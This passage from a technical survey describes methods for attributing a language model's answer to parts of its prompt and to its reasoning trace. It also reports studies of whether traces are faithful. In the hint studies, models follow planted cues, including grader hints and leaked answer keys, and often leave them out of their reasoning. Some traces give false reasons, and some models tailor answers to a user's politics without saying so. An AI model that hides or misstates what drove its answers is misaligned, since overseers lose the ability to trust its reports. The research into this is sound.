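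Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a segment *s* is

τ(*s*) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · *a*_ℓh(*s*)

where *a*_ℓh(*s*) is the total attention that head *h* in layer ℓ pays to the segment's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose one head pays 0.6 of its attention to a necessary rule and 0.1 to an irrelevant sentence, while another pays 0.1 and 0.5. Their average gives the two segments nearly equal scores, 0.35 and 0.30. If AT2 learns a coefficient of 1 for the useful head and 0 for the other, the scores become 0.6 and 0.1.

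Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learned the coefficients from ablations on 2,000 training examples. For each example, they measured the probability of the response under 32 random deletions. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the logits of those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. ContextCite uses 32 passes for every response, so it reaches the same total after 2,000 responses.

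After training, AT2 needs no ablations. Fast attention software often doesn't save the attention weights, so AT2 has to recompute the relevant ones, but it was still more than twice as fast as a single forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass. ContextCite would take at least 32 forward passes to reach similar accuracy.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on summarisation and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. It consistently beat average attention and gradients for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and performed about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate with many ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, which suggests some heads are useful across many kinds of prompt. Coefficients trained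 on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

They then applied AT2 to the intermediate thoughts of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The segments were parts of the reasoning trace and any passage in the prompt, and the task was to predict how deleting them would affect the probability of the final response. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients on one dataset of questions about passages and another of opinion questions. So attention can show which parts of a trace the final response draws on, at least when the rest of the trace stays the same.

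Attention has limits that better coefficients can't remove. The method adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent an interaction in which one segment matters only if another is missing. Attention also reflects all the words a model might write next, not just the one it writes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry point out that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, although only one of them appears in the response.

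Researchers still often compare against both methods. *Jevidence* (2026), which studies the evidence behind a model's immediate decisions, includes AT2, leave-one-out and ContextCite with 128 ablations among its baselines.

### Why long reasoning causes difficulty

ContextCite and AT2 estimate fixed-response effects, so text the model has already written can hide the influence of a deleted segment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this even in short replies. If a prompt gives a man's birth year as 1990 and the model replies, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite might find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

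A reasoning trace can contain hundreds of such intermediate statements. If the trace already contains the answer, all the ablations produce nearly the same logit for that answer, so the fitted weights are close to zero.

Wei and colleagues measured how reliance on the prompt changes during a trace. They fitted a linear equation for each step that predicts the step's log-probability from which prompt segments and earlier steps are present. In the four reasoning models they studied, the prompt's influence relative to that of earlier steps was generally highest at the start, then fell gradually before rising to another peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models first restate the problem and later return to it to check an answer, but have not confirmed this. Looking only at the final answer would miss most of the points where the trace relies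 on the prompt.

Their results also show that an attention-based method that needs less computation than deletion can do much worse. They ranked earlier units by estimated importance, deleted the highest-ranked ones and measured how much less probable the later steps became. On grade-school mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter model, their deletion-based estimates scored 216.7 on a summary of this drop, where higher is better. The attention-based method, which switched off attention in one part of the network, scored 87.4, or 111.4 after some training. This doesn't show that AT2 would do as badly, because AT2 combines heads from every layer. Doubling the number of ablations by also deleting random pairs raised the deletion-based score only to 218.6, possibly because a linear equation has no term for the joint effect of a pair.

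An experimenter could adapt ContextCite to fresh reasoning by replacing the probability of the original text with the share of new runs that give the original answer. With 32 ablations and ten runs of each, this would take 320 runs per prompt, versus 510 for testing 50 segments one at a time. But the shares would be noisy, and the experimenter would have to adjust any share of 0 or 1 before taking its logit, which would otherwise be infinite. And if the original answer needed many premises, randomly deleting half the segments would almost always eliminate it, so the results would barely distinguish one premise from another.

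### Following influence through the trace

Another approach is to keep the original text but trace how influence passes through it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, by Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz, does this with a method called CAGE. It starts from any existing method that can score the direct influence of one piece of text on a later one, such as deletion or gradients. The procedure is:

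1. For each generated sentence, score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the generated text.
2. Change all negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Treat the results as links in a graph. Multiply the links along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and add up the paths.

Suppose the trace for the ferry prompt contains one intermediate sentence, "So today it leaves an hour late," before the answer "10:00". The intermediate sentence gets half its influence from the Sunday rule and half from "Today is Sunday". The answer gets 0.7 of its influence from the intermediate sentence and 0.3 from the line giving the usual 9:00 departure. The Sunday rule and "Today is Sunday" both score zero if only direct influence on the answer is counted. Adding the influence that passes through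 the intermediate sentence raises each score to 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, while the usual time stays at 0.3.

For longer texts, let *A* be the table of direct links, with the influences on each sentence in one row. Multiplying the table by itself gives the influence along all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The total is

*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

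where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum has a last term because text can only be influenced by what comes before it, so no path can loop.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five direct-influence methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured coverage, the share of necessary sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table gives the average coverage when the direct links came from deletion.

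| Model | Direct influence only | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 |

Adding paths improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains were generally smaller with gradient-based links, and three of those scores fell slightly, at most from 0.160 to 0.151. Even with paths, most methods gave an appropriate share of credit to fewer than half of the necessary sentences. Coverage measures which sentences support the correct answer, and these may not be the ones that caused the model's answer.

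A deletion test gives more direct evidence about causes. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores, highest first, and tracked the probability of the original output. If the scores are good, that probability falls quickly, leaving a smaller area under the curve. Adding paths reduced the area in all 120 comparisons, across arithmetic, fact retrieval and questions that need several steps. For Qwen 3 8B on the multi-step questions, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 with deletion-based links. The gain was usually moderate, averaging 11% to 16% depending on the set of tests.

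Steps 2 and 3 prevent the numbers from growing out of control or cancelling out along long paths. In a smaller test on Qwen 3 8B with deletion-based links, the area was 0.186 with both steps, 0.212 without the division and 0.214 without either step. When the links combined attention and gradients, dropping the division made almost no difference (0.346 without it, 0.351 with it).

The two steps also limit what the scores measure. A sentence that makes the answer less likely gets the same score as an irrelevant one. And for any one output sentence, the prompt's scores always add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same answer without the prompt. CAGE therefore divides credit among the prompt's sentences but doesn't estimate how much the answer would change if one were removed. Predicting that change would require converting the shares into effect sizes, using a separate measure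 of how much the answer depends on the prompt.

Following paths through the graph also doesn't show what the model would have written if part of the prompt were removed. In the ferry example, when "Today is Sunday" is removed, the model sometimes assumes that the Sunday rule applies anyway and still answers 10:00. The graph can only show that the line influenced the intermediate sentence.

### Later methods for reasoning models

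Several methods from 2026 also trace influence step by step. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to multi-turn agent conversations. Applying ContextCite recursively, to find the sources of each source, scored higher than applying it once on every measure and for every model tested. However, each application takes 64 forward passes over the conversation, and a recursive search needs many applications. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows direct and indirect contributions through the reasoning of models that read both pictures and text.

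*DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the negative scores that CAGE discards, so it can distinguish text that opposes a response from text that has no effect. It combines a token's influence on the reasoning and on the answer into one contribution, which can be summed over a sentence or passage. Its memory use grows linearly with text length, which matters for long traces. On Qwen3.5-9B, *DeltaTrace* outperformed the competing method FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. On Qwen3-8B, it also recovered the most evidence in all six tasks that hide a relevant passage in a long text.

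Not every new method deals with long reasoning. In one of its tests, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains only the first token of an answer that the model writes directly after reading a paragraph and a question.

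## Predicting the effect by reading the model's reasoning

The simplest way to predict the effect of a removal is to read the reasoning trace. If the trace for the ferry problem contains "Today is Sunday, so the ferry leaves an hour after its usual time", a reader would expect the answer to change if the line about Sunday were removed. This method requires no ablations, no access to the model's internals and no training. It goes wrong when the trace omits something that affected the answer, or includes a long discussion of something that made no difference.

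### How often traces admit a hint

Experimenters often use hints to look for omissions, because they know what they planted and can take it out again. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Choose one of the three wrong options at random and ask again with a hint towards it.
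3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to that option.
4. For influential hints, have a judging model decide whether the trace relies on the hint to reach the answer.

Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Traces that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
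| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This option comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models therefore followed these hints in 11% to 54% of runs. Admission rates also ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

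Admission rates depend heavily on how the experiment is done. Chen and colleagues, who devised the six hint types in 2025, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of admissions, and the model may have changed. The choice of judge alone can matter as much. When Young used a procedure that searched for key phrases before consulting judging models, the admission rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Judgments can differ because a trace can mention the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason.

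Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, so some of the changes must be due to chance. A sixth type of hint, which added no text and only moved the target option to first place, gives a rough idea of how many. Under it, 186 answers changed to the target option. If chance produced as many changes under the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. It would be false for a trace to credit the hint with those changes, and excluding them could raise the admission rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

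A reader who sees only the final reply misses most acknowledgments of the hint. On average, a keyword search found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of the replies that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Preferences in emails and search results

An AI agent may pick up a user's preferences from sources less obvious than an exam hint, such as an email or a browsing history. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted such cues in 5,000 prompts and tested 15 models. ("Chain of thought" is another name for step-by-step reasoning.) In one prompt, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either summarised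 the preference or was raw material from which the model had to infer it.

They checked whether the trace contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. A trace could mention the user's politics once and then argue for that side throughout without containing such a decision. Among answers that matched the preference, explicit decisions were rarer when the preference appeared in a tool result than in a user message, and rarer when it appeared in raw material than in a summary. Both differences held for all 15 models. Telling the models to explain how each source shaped their answer narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models but widened it for four.

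Gema and colleagues then tested how well an untrained reader could detect the tailoring. They had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and score each from 0 to 100. They evaluated the scores using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that followed the preference gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

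GPT-5.6-Luna reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the type of cue. Most of this came from comparing the answer with the prompt. Adding the trace raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable effect for cues in tool results. The trace helped GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reader, slightly more, raising its AUROC by 0.020 to 0.027.

Perfect ranking was probably impossible. Each preference had only two sides, and the researchers counted an answer as positive if it took the user's side and the matching run without the cue took no firm position. Some answers would have taken the user's side by coincidence, and no reader could have identified them.

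### Predicting answers to a changed prompt

An admission rate measures only one kind of error. If every trace named the professor's opinion as an influence, the admission rate would be perfect, but a reader could not use the traces to tell when the opinion had mattered.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers on changed inputs, and it covers both kinds of error. The observer may predict well without the explanation, so the experiment needs a control in which the same observer sees the original prompt, the original answer and the changed prompt, but no explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

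Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this difference by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without)

where *A*_with and *A*_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. The normalised gain is 0.1026/0.2882, or about 0.36, so the explanations eliminated about 36% of the errors.

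Most of the prompts in this experiment describe a person and ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The changed prompt describes another person from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of prompts. Five models, including four of the 18, served as observers. Explanations helped the observers for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

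Explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. The two most accurate observers gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a strong reader may learn less from an explanation than these averages imply.

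A sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's answers even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For GPT-5 models, it went from 35.9% to 31.7%. They interpret the fall as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same data can't. But at least 88% of the gain remained in every family, so most of it did not depend on the model explaining its own answer.

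In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly even with the explanation, though some of them would presumably have been wrong without it too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

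### Which kinds of explanation help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also compares explanations in the final reply with raw reasoning traces for Qwen 3 models. The explanations were consistently more useful to observers. The traces were 5.4 times as long on average, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. Also, only the explanations were written in response to a request to name the important features.

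*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a large advantage for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini first sees a passage, a question, the target model's answer and another question about the same passage, and predicts how the target model will answer the new question. It then predicts again after also seeing an explanation of the original answer. The table shows how much the explanation increased the rate of exact matches with the target model's real answer, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

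| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the prompt | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The most influential word or token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The last two rows use an attribution method based on altering parts of the prompt and observing how the output changes. A stock phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence the method identified, helped far more than the target model's own after-the-fact explanation. When a language model rewrote the attributions as fluent prose, the gain was only about two points.

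Reasoning may have helped partly by making the passage easier to understand. In one example, the target model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly changed its prediction from a founding date of 1890 to no answer. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

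The two experiments differ too much to show whether traces or explanations are better in general. The second experiment used small models that did not produce long traces, and its new question could be about a different part of the passage. Neither experiment removed anything from a prompt. Both used language models as observers, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely these match human readers.

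### Asking directly about a removal

Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, without training it for the task, to judge whether removing a hint from a prompt would change a target model's answer. Opus saw the prompt with the hint and the target model's response. They had already measured the true effect by running the target model ten times with the hint and ten times without it. For each target model and kind of hint, they used 150 cases where the hint mattered and 150 where it didn't.

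| Target model | Kind of hint | Real influences detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 62% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than chance, but missed between a quarter and two thirds of the real influences. The exam results may overstate its accuracy, because hints that made no difference pointed to the correct answer more often than hints that did, which gave the reader an extra clue. The target models also answered without a reasoning trace, so the table doesn't show how much a trace would have helped.

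The wording of the question mattered a lot. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 *why* the model had reached its verdict on a moral dispute, it attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, including those that would have stayed the same without that opinion. An explanation that names a plausible cause is therefore poor evidence that removing the cause would change the answer.

### Finding influences that nobody planted

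In a hint experiment, the reader knows which sentence to suspect. Karvonen and colleagues developed CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study influences that occur in ordinary prompts. Most of these come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the evaluation data, CHIVE works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Run the target model 30 times on each prompt.
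2. **Screen.** A language model reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the target model produces another 30 responses, and a separate model applies the fixed question to each.
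4. **Verify.** A judging model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only high-scoring investigations remain.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

randomNum(10, 2) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10, rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

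Further edits narrowed down the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced the error about 57% of the time, and "range" and "offset" about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, with an error rate of about 93%. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did lowered the rate only to about 73%. Gemma evidently inferred the range from the names, even though its step-by-step account of the arithmetic was correct.

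The agent's explanation could be wrong or incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues evaluate readers on the measured results. They turn each selected experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They keep only experiments where the measured shift was at least 50 points, which makes the claim true, or at most 15, which makes it false. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent considered each of them promising enough to test.

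For Gemma-3-27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Filters then removed claims with vague mechanisms, results that a second agent couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. After filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims, 1,294 remained. From the transcript alone, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.81 on these claims, GPT-5.5 0.82, and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.79. Scores were a few points lower without the filters.

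These results cover many kinds of edit, including renaming, replacing, moving and adding text, so they don't measure how well the readers predict the effects of deletions in particular. But they suggest that a capable reader can often distinguish the real cause of a behaviour from a plausible alternative, even when nobody planted that cause.

### Reading the model's internals as well

A transcript might leave out a cause that is visible inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that interpret activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text:

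- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The reader had the transcript and could use one of the tools up to five times per claim. The table gives the reader's AUROC for Gemma-3-27B.

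| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers, and two made Gemini-3.1-Pro considerably worse. Allowing more consultations made no difference for Claude Opus 4.8, and the tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B.

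One possible reason is that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the text to be edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only three of the 479 true claims had a description stating that the text caused the behaviour. Weaker support appeared in the descriptions for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But these descriptions mostly repeated what the reader could already infer from the transcript, and adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

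The tools changed some of the reader's predictions, usually towards expecting no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. In one earlier test, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named, and it chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

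Similar tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to conceal something, such as a secret word, where the tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the reader needs to know whether it produced the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say that activations may not contain this information, or that better tools or better ways of using them might extract it. They did not let readers intervene on the model, for example by changing its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the readers were supposed to predict.

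The main tests used models with their reasoning turned off. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the evaluation on Qwen3-8B with reasoning, limited to 1,024 tokens per trace. The reader's AUROC from the transcript alone was 0.87, and the tools again did not improve it. The higher score may mean that traces help, but the reasoning model also produced different behaviours and claims, so the comparison with 0.81 does not isolate the effect of the traces. On the 65% of claims where the reader was unsure, the AUROC was 0.78.

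Some traces in this appendix gave the wrong reason. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and a trace attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

Other traces contained no reason for the answer. One prompt was for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but 29 of 30 responses portrayed him as seeking peace. Only three did so when the prompt used a fictional name instead. In 27 of the original 30 traces, the model planned the story without considering how to portray Wilson. To predict the effect of changing the name, a reader would have had to guess that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the instruction.

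### Training models to write more predictive traces

If traces omit influences, one remedy is to train the target model to include them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this by rewarding traces that let another model, the simulator, predict the target's answer to a changed prompt. For hints, each round of training has five steps:

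1. Prepare each question with and without a hint.
2. Run the target model on both versions.
3. Show the simulator the hinted prompt, trace and answer, and have it predict the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the target model rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence. Repeat up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the target model to write traces that led to correct predictions and to avoid those that didn't.

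The training also discourages the model from claiming in its reasoning that something influenced it when it didn't. It isn't meant to stop the model from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave reasons other than the user's opinion. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered that it wasn't wrong.

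Hase and Potts measure the simulator's performance with G-mean:

G-mean = √(*recall* × *specificity*)

Recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects. Specificity is the share of cases without an influence that it correctly identifies. A simulator that detects 36% of influences with no false alarms has a G-mean of 60%, while one that always predicts an influence scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading when most hints have no effect, because a simulator could score well by never predicting an influence.

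The training raised G-mean on hints by about 35 points. Across four datasets, the gain for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 31 to 48 points. On a set of logical entailment problems, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. A control simulator given the answer but no trace did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. Asking the model for more faithful reasoning was much less effective than training. With the best prompt, which described the test to the model, Qwen3-235B scored about 25 points below the trained version.

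The gains were much smaller for more general changes. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The researchers kept only questions that the simulator and the target model answered differently, so the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by about two points. On two of the four datasets, the control simulator also improved, which suggests that the target model's answers had become more consistent rather than its traces more informative. Training did not improve accuracy on a broad set of exam questions.

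Training on hints that favour an answer also did little to improve results on hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour but only from 53% to 57% on hints against. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models have difficulty with negation. They also found no transfer between hints and the more general questions. Training on a few kinds of removal may therefore fail to make traces informative about others, such as deleting a premise or a distractor.

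The method also requires retraining the target model, and the result describes the retrained version. Levy and colleagues instead train the reader and leave the target model unchanged. For comparison, they also use GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as readers without further training.

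## Training a separate model to forecast the effect

Levy and colleagues train a model, the Behavior Forecaster, on thousands of cases in which they removed part of a prompt and measured the effect on the target model's answer. The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. It ranks the effects of removals somewhat better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do from the same transcripts without this training, but little of its accuracy seems to depend on the reasoning trace.

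### How the forecaster works

The main target model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Levy and colleagues add a head to the copy of this model. The head is a small neural network that turns the copy's internal representation of a token (a list of 4,096 numbers) into a single score.

The copy processes the prompt, the reasoning trace, the answer and then the prompt again. Repeating the prompt matters because a language model's representation of a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When the copy first processes "Today is Sunday" in the ferry prompt, it represents those words the same way whether or not the trace later uses them. The second time, the words come after the trace and the answer, so their representation can reflect both. The head scores only the second occurrence of the prompt.

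The forecast for a segment *s* takes three steps:

1. The head gives each token *t* of the segment a score *z*ₜ, which can be any number.
2. The average of these scores is *z̄*ₛ.
3. The logistic function turns the average into a forecast between 0 and 1: *â*ₛ = 1/(1 + e^(−*z̄*ₛ)).

During training, the forecast is compared with the measured label *a*ₛ using the cross-entropy loss

−*a*ₛ log *â*ₛ − (1 − *a*ₛ) log(1 − *â*ₛ)

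averaged over the segments of the prompt. Suppose the head gives the three words of "Today is Sunday" scores of 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, so the forecast is 0.88. If the label is 0.7, as in the ferry example, the loss is 0.73. A forecast of 0.12 would have a loss of 1.53, and a perfect forecast of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for that label.

When segments that look alike have different labels, the forecaster does best by predicting their average. It therefore learns both the real effects and the upward bias that clipping adds to noisy labels.

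Training took less than a day on four graphics processors, and one forward pass gives the forecasts for all segments of a new prompt. Producing the labels takes far more computation. If the other prompts have as many segments on average as the test prompts, the full collection of 5,628 prompts has about 330,000 segments. At ten runs per segment, labeling them all takes about 3.3 million runs of the target model.

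### The three datasets

| Dataset | Task | Segment removed | Prompts | Test prompts | Test segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Check a claim against evidence from Wikipedia | One bullet point of evidence | 2,000 | 100 | 3,155 |
| RuleTaker | Decide whether a statement is true or false | One statement | 1,628 | 81 | 11,740 |
| TreeCut | Work out a price, or reply that it is unknown | One paragraph of evidence | 2,000 | 100 | 1,425 |

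Levy and colleagues split the data by prompt, so segments of the same prompt never appear in both training and testing. For the main results, they trained on 95% of the prompts and tested on the other 5%. When they needed to choose between several saved versions of a forecaster, they trained on 85% and used 10% to choose.

The training loss averages over the segments of each prompt, so prompts have equal weight however many segments they contain, but the test score gives every segment equal weight. RuleTaker supplies 29% of the prompts but 72% of the 16,320 segments scored in the test, and one RuleTaker prompt has about ten times the weight of a TreeCut prompt.

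### Accuracy compared with untrained readers

The main measure is rank correlation across all test segments. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which Levy and colleagues calculated by resampling whole prompts 5,000 times.

| Method | OLMo-3-7B-Think | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.731 (0.701 to 0.756) | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 (0.650 to 0.727) | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 (0.629 to 0.713) | 0.417 |
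| Target model, asked in the same conversation | 0.226 | |
| Target model, asked in a new conversation | 0.167 | |
| Attention from the answer to the segment | 0.160 | 0.016 |

For OLMo, the forecaster leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.041 (interval 0.013 to 0.068) and GPT-5.4 by 0.059 (interval 0.027 to 0.088). A one-sided permutation test, which checks only for differences in the forecaster's favour, gave *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.011. A two-sided test would roughly double both, putting the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 above the usual 0.05 threshold. The intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, and training the forecaster again from a different random start could give a somewhat different score.

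The ordinary correlations are 0.931 for the forecaster, 0.890 for GPT-5.4 and 0.888 for Claude Opus 4.6, so all three are good at finding the segments with large effects. Halving every forecast would change neither kind of correlation, so these scores don't show whether a forecast of 0.6 means a 60% drop.

The trained forecaster's lead over both readers is much larger for Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller target model. A weak model may depart more often from the logic of a problem. A trained forecaster can learn these departures from examples, while an untrained reader has to anticipate them. Levy and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

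The instructions to the readers may also have widened the gap. Both prompts told the reader to answer 0 if the original answer would still be more likely than a different one after the removal, and 1 if a different answer would be more likely. But the labels measure how much the probability of the original answer falls, so a reader who followed this instruction could give 0 to a removal whose label is 0.4. The prompts were also inconsistent, because both asked for a decimal score and GPT-5.4's asked how much the chance of the same answer would fall. Neither reader saw examples with measured effects, which might have made the task clearer.

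The comparison favoured the readers in other ways. They are much larger than the forecaster and reasoned at length before replying. Levy and colleagues also tried three wordings on 100 samples from the evaluation set and kept the best one for each reader.

The other two baselines are weak. The attention score uses only the last layer, averages over all its heads and counts only attention from the final answer. By that point the trace has often restated what the model needs from the prompt. AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head, would be a stronger baseline, as would a few dozen ablations. The target model scored poorly when it read its own transcripts, but this may be partly because it had to list a separate number for every segment, and a RuleTaker prompt has about 145 segments.

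The forecaster also leads on each dataset separately for OLMo, but by less over the better of the two readers.

| Dataset | Behavior Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.660 | 0.574 | 0.621 | 0.209 |
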